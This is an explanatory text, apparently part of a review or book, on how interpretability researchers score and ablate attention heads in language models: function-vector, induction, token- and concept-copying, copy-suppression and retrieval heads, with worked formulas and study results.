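### The function-vector score

Function-vector heads carry a summary of the task, called a function vector, which researchers can extract and add to the model's computation. For example, a model tends to give antonyms when the vector for antonyms is added, even if its prompt contains no useful examples. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models to determine which matter more for in-context learning. The models, which have 70 million to 7 billion parameters, are seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B.

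They score each head by activation patching. For a task t, such as giving antonyms, the steps are as follows:

1. Run the model on 100 prompts, each with ten correct examples and a question, and average the head's output over them. Call the average ā_t.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt p̃ twice, once unchanged and once with the head's output replaced by ā_t.
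4. Subtract the probability of the correct answer y in the unchanged run from its probability in the patched run.

In symbols, with f(·)[y] for the model's probability of y and a for the head's output:

S_FV = f(p̃ | a := ā_t)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

Suppose a shuffled prompt is "hot: short, tall: cold, big:" and the model gives "small" a probability of 0.05. If inserting the head's average output raises this to 0.12, the head scores 0.07 on that prompt. The head's final score is the average over all prompts in 37 tasks.

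Unlike the prefix-matching score, which measures where a head attends, this score measures whether the head's output can restore a behaviour that the shuffled prompt disrupted. As a check, Yin and Steinhardt summed the average outputs of the top 2% of heads and inserted the result into the residual stream a third of the way through the model. In most models, though not Pythia-2.8B, this restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling.

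The scores were very low in Pythia-70M and Llama 2 7B, so the top-2% tag may mean less in those two models than in the others.

### How far the two tags overlap

In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common. In the other five, the overlap was between 5% and 15%. This suggests that the two tags label mostly different heads. The function-vector heads tend to be in slightly later layers.

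The two scores are nonetheless related. Function-vector heads tend to have high induction scores, and in most of the models the top induction heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile by function-vector score.

Induction and function-vector scores may be related because some heads change from one type to the other during training. Yin and Steinhardt examined saved checkpoints of the Pythia models, which trained for 143,000 steps. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which then fell as their function-vector scores rose. They found no head that changed in the opposite direction. An induction tag from an early checkpoint may therefore be out of date by the end of training.

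There are two possible explanations for why the induction scores of some function-vector heads fall during training. Induction may be a simpler mechanism that helps a head learn the more complex one, which the head then switches to. Alternatively, these heads may keep doing both jobs, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention now serves several purposes. The second explanation implies that heads with no induction function should matter less for few-shot tasks, but removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still substantially reduced few-shot performance. The first doesn't account for the function-vector heads whose induction scores were low throughout training.

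### Ablation with exclusion

Yin and Steinhardt then removed between 1% and 20% of the heads in each model by mean ablation. To keep the test separate from the scoring, they computed function-vector scores on 26 of the 37 tasks and measured accuracy on the remaining 11 plus 8 new ones. Removing heads by function-vector score lowered accuracy the most, and the difference was larger in bigger models. Removing heads by induction score lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, in line with Crosbie and Shutova's results. As the number of removed heads grew, the two kinds of removal came to lower accuracy about equally.

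By then, however, the two sets shared more and more heads. To separate their effects, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment "with exclusion". When they removed heads by induction score, they skipped any head in the top 2% by function-vector score, and vice versa. In a model with 1,024 heads, for example, removing 50 induction heads means setting aside the 20 heads with the highest function-vector scores, then removing the 50 remaining heads with the highest induction scores.

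In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered it considerably. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head had similar effects, so a study of only very small models could easily miss the difference. The findings also held when the researchers replaced a head's output with zero or with the output of another random head.

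Most of the loss in few-shot accuracy in the first experiment therefore came from removing heads that rank high on both scores. Once a head's function-vector score is known, a high induction score adds little to a prediction of how much few-shot accuracy will fall. Induction may still be useful in those heads. Excluding them from removal leaves all their functions intact, so it can't show which ones the model was using.

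It is less clear how much of Crosbie and Shutova's result this explains. They didn't exclude function-vector heads, but their tasks also suit induction better. In the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks, the right answer always appears in the prompt, and a head could find a similar example and copy the label after it. The antonym of a new word usually isn't in the prompt, so a head can't copy it. Neither study tried excluding function-vector heads on the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks, which would show how much of the damage comes from losing induction itself.

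### Few-shot accuracy and token-loss difference

The choice of measure matters even more. Both few-shot accuracy and Olsson and colleagues' comparison of early and late tokens are called in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt call the second measure the token-loss difference, and compute it as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, averaged over 10,000 texts. If a model's loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the difference is 0.4. A larger difference means the model gains more from additional context.

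The ranking reverses for the token-loss difference. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads (again with exclusion) affected it more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. In the smallest models, neither kind of removal had much more effect than removing random heads. Olsson and colleagues' finding is compatible with the few-shot results because they concern different abilities. Long texts repeat names and phrases, and an induction head can help predict the repeats from the first occurrence. A few-shot test checks a single answer, which the model may have to work out from the pattern of the examples.

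The same distinction limits what training experiments can prove. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated how much each training text contributed to the formation of induction heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They then retrained the models over the period when these heads form, either ignoring or repeating the most influential texts, which made up at most 10% of the data. Ignoring these texts delayed the induction heads and weakened in-context learning, while repeating them had the opposite effects. Doing the same with an equal number of random texts didn't noticeably change how the heads formed.

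This is stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing, but in this experiment Chen and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing losses at late and early tokens, not by testing few-shot accuracy. The influential texts were also unusually repetitive, with many passages of XML and LaTeX markup and some strings of the same few characters. Changing how often a model sees such texts could affect any component that learns from repetition, and the researchers acknowledge that there could be hidden common causes.

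### Copying tokens and copying words

Even copying involves more than one kind of head. A model can repeat "waxwing" piece by piece, as "w", "ax" and "wing", or carry over the meaning of the whole word. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) introduces two patching scores to tell these kinds of head apart and tests them on Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b.

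Their clean prompt contains a run of random tokens followed by a multi-token name or other expression. After a line break, it repeats the random tokens and the first token of the expression. In the corrupted prompt, different random tokens replace everything before the line break, so there is nothing left to copy. The researchers take one head's output at the last repeated random token in the clean run and insert it at the same position in the corrupted run.

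In the "waxwing" example, this position comes just before "w". A head that copies one token at a time should help the model to predict "w" there. If its output also makes "ax" more likely at the next position, the head may have passed on the whole word. The concept-copying score measures this second effect:

ConceptCopying = average over expressions c of [P(c₂ | corrupted prompt, head patched) − P(c₂ | corrupted prompt)]

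Here c₂ is the second token of the expression. The token-copying score uses a sequence r of random tokens in place of the expression and measures the change in the probability of its first token:

TokenCopying = average over sequences r of [P(r₁ | corrupted prompt, head patched) − P(r₁ | corrupted prompt)]

A single head can have a tiny effect. In Llama-2-7b, the highest concept-copying score was 0.0011, about a tenth of a percentage point, yet it was roughly ten times the next head's score. Concept-copying and token-copying scores were uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b and negatively correlated in the other three models, so the heads that copy tokens are generally not the ones that copy words.

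Feucht and colleagues also compared the patching scores with attention, multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector, which discounts resting positions. In Llama-2-7b, a head's token-copying score correlated at 0.63 with its attention to the next token to copy, the target of the prefix-matching test. Attention therefore accounts for about 40% of the variation in the heads' effects. Researchers can use it as a first filter for token-copying heads, but will misjudge some of them. Concept-copying scores correlated at 0.44 with attention to the last token of the expression, such as "wing" in "waxwing".

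The researchers gave the models a list of ten words followed by the start of a parallel list. The second list was a copy of the first, its English translation, or a list of synonyms or antonyms. In another version, both lists were made of random tokens. The researchers then used mean ablation to remove the top heads in each ranking.

In Llama-2-7b, removing the token-copying heads broke the copying of random tokens but left translation, synonyms and antonyms intact. Removing the concept-copying heads damaged those three tasks but not the copying of random tokens. The model could still copy English words after either removal, presumably because either kind of head is enough. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but removing the token-copying heads from Pythia-6.9b gave less clear results. The separation was also weaker for single-token words.

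Models without their top 32 token-copying heads often paraphrased a text they were supposed to repeat. Llama-2-7b changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and reordered the rest of the sentence. Llama-3-8b, given a short Python loop to copy, wrote a more compact expression that does the same thing. A test that checks only whether the output has the same meaning would therefore underestimate the effect of removing these heads.

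Function-vector heads have a different role from concept-copying heads. When Feucht and colleagues transferred the outputs of concept-copying heads from a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt to a Japanese-to-Chinese one, the model tended to give the word from the Spanish prompt, but in Chinese. When they transferred the outputs of function-vector heads between translation prompts, the model kept the original word but changed the output language. The division isn't complete, since in each of the two Llama models, one head ranks first for both concept copying and function vectors.

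### When the top five heads are not enough

Exact copying of random tokens is the behaviour closest to the prefix-matching test, so the induction tag should predict it best. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, put this to a direct test. Six models read 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. The first copy is unpredictable, but a model that can copy should predict the second one well. Wang calls the difference the induction gain:

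G = average loss on the first copy − average loss on the second copy

In GPT-2 small, the loss is 12.61 on the first copy and 0.21 on the second, a gain of 12.40. Wang then used mean ablation to remove the five heads that attended most to the induction target. The loss on the second copy rose to 7.65 while the loss on the first hardly changed, so the gain fell by 60.8%. Removing five random heads from the same layers typically reduced the gain by 0.5%. Results varied widely across the six models.

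| Model | Heads in the model | Gain lost after removing the top five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 60.8% |
| GPT-2 medium | 384 | 4.7% |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 3.6% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 144 | 63.7% |
| Pythia-160m | 144 | 60.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 41.3% |

The figure for GPT-Neo is hard to interpret because that model is fragile. Removing 32 random heads from it destroyed 63.5% to 97.1% of the gain, depending on how Wang chose them. Without GPT-Neo, the range is 3.6% to 60.8%. Five heads are a smaller share of a larger model, which may explain some of the variation but can't explain all of it, since Pythia-2.8B has the most heads and still lost far more than GPT-2 medium or large.

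The missing capacity lies in heads outside the top five. Wang had grouped each model's heads from the weights alone, by measuring how strongly each head can read what earlier heads write. One group in GPT-2 small contained 30 heads, including the top five. Removing the whole group destroyed 94.7% of the gain, compared with about 2% for random sets of the same size. Removing only the other 25 destroyed 72.9%, more than removing the top five did.

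One of those 25 is a previous-token head that supplies information to the induction heads. Removing it alone reduced the gain by only 1.9%, and removing the other 24 without it reduced the gain by 13.5%. Removing all 25 reduced the gain by far more than these two figures combined, so the heads must partly compensate for each other. In GPT-2 medium, the top five heads seem almost irrelevant by themselves, but removing the 42 other heads in their group reduced the gain by 75.4%. The grouping is a less practical guide in large models, because the corresponding group in Pythia-2.8B contained 443 heads.

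### Does a stronger signature mean greater dependence?

If high induction scores made a head important, training that raises the scores should make a model rely more on its induction heads. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text, with or without short copying exercises. Each exercise was 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens in the original order or reversed, and a third version mixed the two. An exercise preceded half of the natural texts at first, and this share fell steadily to zero during training. Models of the same size received the same amount of computation.

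The exercises strengthened the induction signature only in the two smaller model sizes, where induction activity peaked two to three layers earlier than in models trained only on natural text. In the largest size, the natural-text model had earlier and higher peaks, and 12 of its selected heads had positive scores, compared with 6 in the model trained on copying in the original order.

Sabry and Belz next removed the heads with the highest induction scores in each layer and tested the models on 19 few-shot tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list. They describe the removed heads as the top 2% per layer, but each layer has only 12 to 24 heads, so they removed one head from every layer, including layers that may have no induction head. The table gives the relative change in accuracy, in percent, after removing the tagged heads and after removing the same number of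 random heads.

| Training | 0.13B: tagged / random | 0.5B: tagged / random | 1B: tagged / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6 / +17.0 | −14.6 / −4.2 | −19.5 / −4.0 |
| Copying in order | −4.9 / +7.3 | −10.3 / +3.8 | −14.5 / −2.6 |
| Copying in reverse | −5.3 / +5.3 | −8.3 / −1.2 | −12.9 / +0.7 |
| Mixture | −19.2 / 0.0 | −12.5 / 0.0 | −8.7 / −4.0 |

At each model size, removing the tagged heads reduced accuracy most in the model trained on natural text. The researchers conclude that training on natural text concentrates induction in a few essential heads, while training on the exercises spreads it across redundant ones. The contrast was clearest in the smallest models. Training on copying in order moved induction activity to earlier layers, but removing the tagged heads reduced accuracy by only 4.9%, compared with 22.6% after training on natural text.

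The results of removing random heads make this conclusion less certain. In the smallest natural-text model, removing random heads raised accuracy by 17%, which suggests a lot of noise. Subtracting the effect of removing random heads from the effect of removing tagged heads also changes the ranking of the middle-size models. The natural-text model has a net loss of 10.4 points, less than the 14.1 points for copying in order and the 12.5 points for the mixture. In the largest size, the natural-text model still has the biggest net loss, at 15.5 points, but the model trained on reversed copying loses nearly as much, at 13.6 points.

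The experiment better supports the more modest claim that raising induction scores doesn't reliably improve few-shot learning. On 14 standard benchmarks, models of the same size performed about equally well however they were trained. On the 19 few-shot tasks, the largest model did best when trained only on natural text. The exercises replaced some of the natural text in training, which may explain part of that difference.

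### Which behaviours the tag predicts

The induction tag is most useful for predicting how removing heads affects exact repetition, especially of meaningless text. Someone who wants to weaken verbatim copying but preserve translation has good reason to start with heads that have high prefix-matching scores and then check them with the token-copying score. Removing only the top few heads may have almost no effect, as in GPT-2 medium, so measuring the size of the effect requires ablating the whole set.

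Removing induction-tagged heads also damages performance on tasks in which the model must learn arbitrary labels from its prompt, although function-vector heads may be responsible for some of the damage. In models above 1 billion parameters, the function-vector score is better than the induction tag at predicting which heads matter for few-shot tasks in general. For translation and synonym tasks, the heads identified by the concept-copying score matter more than those that copy single tokens.

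## Scores for heads that suppress copying

Some attention heads lower the logit of the token they attend to. The ordinary copying score can't identify them because it sets negative effects to zero. The best understood of these heads is L10H7 in GPT-2 small (layer 10, head 7, both counted from zero). In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied what this head does across ordinary web text. They call heads that mainly reduce the model's confidence in particular tokens "negative heads" and L10H7's mechanism "copy suppression".

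Their main example is the text "All's fair in love and". The mechanism has three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict "love" as the next token, which has already appeared in the text.
2. This prediction is part of the residual stream at "and", where L10H7 computes its query, and it causes the head to attend back to "love".
3. The head's OV circuit lowers the logit of "love".

When the head lowers the logit of "love", softmax gives "war" a higher probability even if the logit of "war" stays the same. Most heads in GPT-2 small concentrate the model's predictions on fewer tokens, but L10H7 spreads them out and makes the model less overconfident.

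### The OV, QK and behavioural tests

The OV test uses the table that shows how attending to each token changes every logit. McDougall and colleagues represented each token by the first feed-forward layer's output for it instead of by its embedding, because later layers of GPT-2 small seem to rely more on that output. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten tokens whose logits fell most. Ten tokens chosen at random would include it about 0.02% of the time. Many of the exceptions were function words, such as "of" and "that".

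The result largely holds on real text. When L10H7 put more than 10% of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time, but it often wasn't the most suppressed. After attending to "prisons", for example, the head may suppress "prison" even more. A test that counts only the most suppressed token would miss more than half of these cases.

The QK test measures which earlier tokens attract the head's attention. McDougall and colleagues used a token's unembedding vector as the query, which represents a residual stream that predicts that token. They used the first feed-forward layer's output for every token in the vocabulary as the keys. The predicted token's own key was the strongest match in 95.72% of cases.

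A head that attends to earlier copies of the current token might also pass this test, because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to produce logits. The vector for predicting "love" is therefore also the embedding of "love" as an input. To check this explanation, McDougall and colleagues replaced the query with the first feed-forward layer's output, which represents "love" as the current token. L10H7's preference for the matching key became much weaker, while L3H0, a duplicate-token head, matched better with the new query. L10H7 therefore responds to the token the model is predicting, and same-token matching can't explain its attention.

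The behavioural test checks whether the whole mechanism operates on real text. McDougall and colleagues took the 5% of predictions where mean-ablating L10H7 increased the loss most, which account for half of the head's benefit to the model. They sampled from these and counted a case as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

- A token already in the text was among the model's ten strongest predictions just before L10H7.
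- That token was one of the two to which the head attended most.
- That token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

They read the model's predictions before L10H7 with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at that point. All three conditions held in 80% of the sampled cases. The sample included only cases where the head helped a lot, so this figure doesn't describe all text. Across the whole dataset, L10H7 made the prediction worse almost as often as it made it better.

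### An ablation that keeps only copy suppression

Passing these tests doesn't rule out that L10H7 also does something else. McDougall and colleagues therefore deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, and measured how much of its effect remained. Their mechanism-preserving ablation treats the head's output as a sum of vectors, one from each earlier token, and restricts it in two ways:

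1. It keeps only the vectors from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicts most strongly at the current position, and replaces the others with their averages.
2. It reduces each remaining vector to the part that lies along the attended token's own unembedding vector, and keeps that part only if it lowers the token's logit.

In "All's fair in love and", the ablated head can still lower the logit of "love" by attending to "love". If the intact head also raised the logit of an unrelated word, the ablation would remove that effect.

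They compared the model's predictions before and after the ablation by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical. For comparison, they also mean-ablated the head's whole direct effect on the logits. The score is:

effect explained = 1 − (average KL divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (average KL divergence with the direct effect removed)

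If removing the direct effect gives a divergence of 0.100 and keeping only copy suppression gives 0.023, the score is 1 − 0.023/0.100, or 77%. L10H7 scored 76.9%. The OV restriction alone gave 81.1% and the QK restriction alone gave 95.2%, so nearly all of the head's direct effect comes from attending to tokens that the model already predicts.

The 76.9% is a share of the change in the model's predictions, not the share of tokens on which the head suppresses copying. By other measures, copy suppression accounted for 82% of the head's net effect on the loss, where helpful and harmful changes cancel out, but only 45% when the size of every change is counted regardless of direction.

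The ablation also leaves the head's attention weights in place, so it doesn't test what produces them. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention using only the part of the residual stream that predicts each token, they preserved 25% of the effect. They raised this to 61% by including related words, such as plurals, and fitting two numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Something else in the residual stream must also influence the head's attention.

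A score of 50% wouldn't be a good cut-off for tagging other heads. L10H7 scored highest of the heads in GPT-2 small's last three layers, but many of the others also scored above 50%.

### Tagging heads with negative effects

Ranking heads by positive contribution misses negative heads. In the Mary-and-John sentences, L10H7 and another negative head, L11H10, lower the logit of the right answer, "Mary", because the name movers already predict it. Ranking heads by the absolute size of their effect would include both, but researchers would still need the sign to label them correctly.

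Prefix matching can mislabel these heads as induction heads, since it doesn't measure what a head writes. Olsson and colleagues found heads in large models that attend to the induction target but lower its logit, and McDougall and colleagues call them anti-induction heads. L10H7 ranked first in GPT-2 small both for suppressing repeated random tokens and for suppressing names in the Mary-and-John sentences. (Sabry and Belz use "anti-induction" for something else, copying a sequence in reverse order, so the near-zero anti-induction scores in their models aren't evidence about suppression.)

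*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) introduces a score that covers suppression and requires no input text. The score uses the same table of OV effects and a set of token pairs (s, t), such as countries and their capitals. The ordinary version is the share of pairs for which t is among the k tokens that the head raises most when it attends to s. The suppressive version reverses the table's signs, so it is the share of pairs for which t is among the k tokens that the head lowers most. For copy suppression, s and t are the same token.

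They calculated these scores for six models, including Llama-3.1 70B, and tagged heads that scored at least 15%. For copying, they set k to 1 in most models and to 3 in the Llama models, which have larger vocabularies. Such a small k matters for heads like L10H7, which often suppress a related word more than the attended one. The score also doesn't account for the QK circuit, so a head can be tagged even if it doesn't attend to tokens that the model is predicting.

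A head may also both promote and suppress tokens. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examines how models list several answers to one question, which requires them to recall new answers without repeating old ones. Most heads did both, and heads that promoted tokens more often also tended to suppress tokens more often. In such a task, a head's promotion and suppression rates are more informative than a single label.

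### Self-repair

Copy suppression also makes ablation results harder to interpret. Suppose a copying head adds 3 to a token's logit and a later negative head responds by subtracting 1. If a researcher removes the copying head, the negative head has nothing to suppress and the logit falls by only 2, so the ablation understates the copying head's contribution. Researchers call this kind of compensation by later components self-repair.

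McDougall and colleagues measured this after removing the three name movers from GPT-2 small. For each later component c, they compared its contribution to the logit gap between the two names before the removal (x_c) and after it (y_c). The component's share of self-repair is:

share = (y_c − x_c) / Σ_i (y_i − x_i)

If a negative head's contribution goes from −2.0 to −0.5, it adds 1.5 to the self-repair, even though it still pushes against the right answer. If the changes in all later components add up to 5, its share is 30%. L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

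A further experiment confirmed that the name movers control L10H7 and L11H10. In the intact model, both heads attend more to "Mary" than to "John". When McDougall and colleagues replaced the input these heads receive from the name movers with input from other sentences, the difference in attention fell to 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10.

Backup heads, which account for much of the remaining repair, attend less to a name while the name movers are predicting it. Once the name movers are removed, backup heads attend to the name more and raise its logit. Negative heads also offset the damage, but amplifying one would lower the name's logit, whereas amplifying a backup head would raise it.

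Negative heads can also make each other look less important. L10H7 normally suppresses a token before L11H10 reads the residual stream. If L10H7 is removed, the token's prediction is still strong when it reaches L11H10, which suppresses it instead. The effect of removing L10H7 alone therefore understates its role.

Self-repair occurs on ordinary text as well as on sentences about names. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it by removing individual heads from several families of models. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the removed head's direct effect. If removing a head eliminates its direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

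By one estimate, the final normalisation step may account for about 30% of self-repair. This step divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which increases the contributions of everything that remains. Even heads in the last layer can therefore appear less important than they are. The repair is usually incomplete and varies greatly from token to token, and sometimes the right token's logit even rises after the ablation. Researchers therefore can't correct for self-repair by multiplying every result by a fixed factor.

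### Suppressing heads in other models

The evidence is weaker outside GPT-2 small. McDougall and colleagues ran the QK test on every head in GPT-2 medium, and the two that stood out were among the three heads that most strongly opposed the right answer on the Mary-and-John sentences. They also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which use separate matrices for embedding and unembedding, so the behaviour doesn't require a shared matrix. They didn't work out the mechanism in GPT-2 medium or the Pythia models.

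Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tracked suppressing heads through the training of three Pythia models. In each fully trained model, they selected the head whose ablation most weakened the preference for "Mary" over "John". All three selected heads attend to the second "John" and lower that name's logit.

Early in training, the models temporarily prefer "John". In Pythia-160M at step 2,000, other heads already promote "John", but the head that later suppresses copying puts less than 1% of its attention on the second "John". By step 3,000, that share has risen to 85%. Dahiya and Blondin copied this head's final weights into the early model and left everything else unchanged. The table's last column compares the resulting improvement in the logit gap with the full improvement over the rest of training.

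| Model | Selected head | Fall in logit gap after ablating it in the finished model | Share of later improvement recovered by copying its weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | L8H9 | 2.66 | 35.3% |
| Pythia-410M | L12H12 | 1.76 | 67.9% |
| Pythia-1B | L11H0 | 1.59 | 40.5% |

This is strong evidence that the selected heads suppress the repeated name. But selecting heads by ablation on one task doesn't show that they attend to "John" because of predictions from earlier layers. The QK test checks that part of the mechanism in L10H7. The selected heads also help the model choose the right name, whereas L10H7 works against it in the same sentences.

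A head can suppress copying without depending on an earlier prediction. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes small models in which the suppressing head runs in parallel with the copying head and can't receive its output. Both heads attend to the same tokens, and the suppressing head slightly adjusts the copying head's effect.

A drop in a token's logit is not enough to identify copy suppression, because a model can also lower the logit without a suppressing head. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with versions that contain "not". In Gemma 3 12B, negation made "Madrid" less likely partly because the heads that retrieve it paid less attention to "Spain".

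### Edits at suppressing heads

Most of the evidence on editing these heads comes from one task. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small repeated the false answer in 96% of cases. According to direct logit attribution, L10H7 and L11H10 opposed the false answer most strongly. Removing both heads reduced true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

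Ortu and colleagues then amplified the suppression. In each of the two heads, they multiplied the attention from the last token to the false answer by 5. They did this after softmax, so the other attention weights didn't change. The share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same edit to three heads raised the share from 30% to 50%.

The heads suppress copied answers whether or not those answers are true. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, repeated the experiment with the true answer in the first sentence. Multiplying the attention by 10 then reduced true answers to less than 70% in both models. When they instead amplified random heads from the same layers of GPT-2 small on the original prompts, the model mostly continued to repeat the false answer, so the effect is specific to the chosen heads.

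Suppressing the false answer also doesn't supply the true one. In 62.3% of the prompts for GPT-2 small, the subject contained the true answer. With the attention multiplied by 10, the model gave the true answer in 71% of these prompts. In the rest, it gave the true answer in only 23% and neither answer in 45%.

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) found that the edit's success depends on the subject and wording. After the edit, true answers outnumbered false ones in only three subject areas, including cars and computers, where product names often contain the manufacturer's name. Without any edit, rewording the second sentence as a question raised the share of true answers from about 5% to 50%, roughly as much as amplifying the two heads did.

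They also tried the approach on Llama 3.1 8B. One head strongly promoted the false answer, but they found no comparably strong heads opposing it. They switched off the copying head and, separately, multiplied by 5 the attention of the two heads that most favoured the true answer. These edits raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Suppression may be spread over more heads in this model, or direct logit attribution may have missed the important ones.

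There is little other evidence on editing copy-suppression heads in larger models. No published study appears to have run the OV, QK and behavioural tests on every head in a model this size and then edited the heads that passed.

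## The copy-and-paste score for retrieval heads

A retrieval head finds a piece of information in a long text and copies it into the model's answer. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the label and the usual score. As with prefix matching, a head scores higher when it attends to a token that the model then writes, but here a question determines which part of the text the model should copy.

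### The test and the formula

The score uses the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023 to check how well models use long inputs. A researcher inserts one sentence (the needle) into a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a question that only this sentence answers. One needle is a tip for visitors to San Francisco, that nothing there beats eating a sandwich in Dolores Park when the sun is out. Wu and colleagues inspected the models' outputs to make sure the models couldn't answer from memory.

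As the model writes its answer, the researchers record where each head attends. At each step, a head gets credit for copying if it meets two conditions:

1. The token that the model generates is one of the needle's tokens.
2. The position to which the head attends most lies inside the needle and holds that same token.

The score for one trial is the share of the needle that the head copied:

retrieval score = |g_h ∩ k| / |k|

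Here k is the set of tokens in the needle and g_h is the set of tokens that head h copied. If the needle has ten tokens and the head meets both conditions for nine of them, its score is 9/10, or 0.9.

Wu and colleagues used three combinations of question, needle and haystack. They tested each at 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, with the needle at 10 depths from the start of the text to the end, for a total of 3 × 20 × 10 = 600 trials per model. A head's final score is its average over the trials, and a head that scores 0.1 or more counts as a retrieval head. This cut-off is far above chance, because a head with no preference would almost never attend most to the one right token among thousands.

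The denominator is the length of the whole needle, so the score also depends on how much of the needle the model repeats. If the needle has 15 tokens and the model answers with only three of them, no head can score above 0.2 on that trial. A model that gives short answers could therefore appear to have fewer retrieval heads than one that gives longer answers.

### How many heads pass

Wu and colleagues scored models from four families (Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5). Depending on the model, 45% to 73% of heads scored exactly zero, and another 25% to 52% scored above zero but below 0.1. Only about 3% to 6% passed the 0.1 threshold.

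A base model's retrieval scores correlated above 0.8 with those of its variants, which included models trained further on long texts, models tuned for chat, and Mixtral, which has several alternative feed-forward networks in each layer. Wu and colleagues conclude that retrieval heads form during the original pretraining and that later training mostly reuses them. Someone who has tagged the retrieval heads in a base model can therefore expect many of the tags to hold in its fine-tuned versions.

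Across families, the correlation was below 0.1. Wu and colleagues attribute this to different pretraining, but it would be low in any case because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads together with their weights doesn't change the model's output, so head 7 in layer 10 of one model has no particular relation to head 7 in layer 10 of another.

The number of tagged heads depends heavily on the cut-off. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) repeated the 600 trials in five languages but used a cut-off of 0.01. They tagged every head that passed in at least one language, which came to 183 to 212 heads in each of three models, or 18% to 26% of the total. *From Interpretability to Performance*, a 2026 paper on using retrieval heads in training, leaves the cut-off as an adjustable setting.

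### Retrieval score and activation frequency

Heads with the same average score can behave very differently, so Wu and colleagues also report activation frequency, the share of trials in which a head copies at least one token of the needle. The following made-up heads, tested on ten-token needles, show how the two numbers differ.

| Behaviour | Retrieval score | Activation frequency |
|---|---|---|
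| Copies nine tokens in every trial | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Copies two tokens in every trial | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Copies the whole needle in one trial out of five | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Copies the whole needle in one trial out of twenty | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The second and third heads have the same retrieval score, but removing the second would slightly affect every answer, while removing the third might ruin a fifth of them and leave the rest unchanged. The fourth head scores below the cut-off even though it copies perfectly when it is active.

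Twelve heads had an activation frequency of 1 in a version of Llama 2 7B trained for long texts, as did 36 heads in the long-text version of Yi-6B. The weaker retrieval heads copied only certain tokens or acted only in certain contexts. On the San Francisco needle, for example, some heads copied the whole sentence and others copied only a phrase such as "in Dolores Park".

### Masking the tagged heads

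To test whether the models need these heads, Wu and colleagues masked growing numbers of them and ran the needle test with new needles. With the top 50 heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100. Masking the same number of randomly chosen heads lowered scores much less.

Once the heads scoring above about 0.4 were masked, the models began to leave out parts of the needle, such as the park or the sandwich. As more heads were masked, they increasingly made up fluent but false answers, such as going to the beach. Unmasked models also sometimes failed the test. When they invented an answer, their retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the text, where inactive heads usually attend. When they copied the wrong passage, the heads were active but attended to the wrong place.

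*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) found an even sharper contrast with a needle containing a random five-character passphrase. In OLMo-2-7B, zeroing the outputs of 87 tagged heads reduced accuracy from 100% to 0%, while zeroing those of 87 random untagged heads had no effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing 58 tagged heads reduced accuracy only to 58%, so either the test missed some important heads or others took over. Bayram's test for tagging heads is simpler than the one described above and selects a partly different set.

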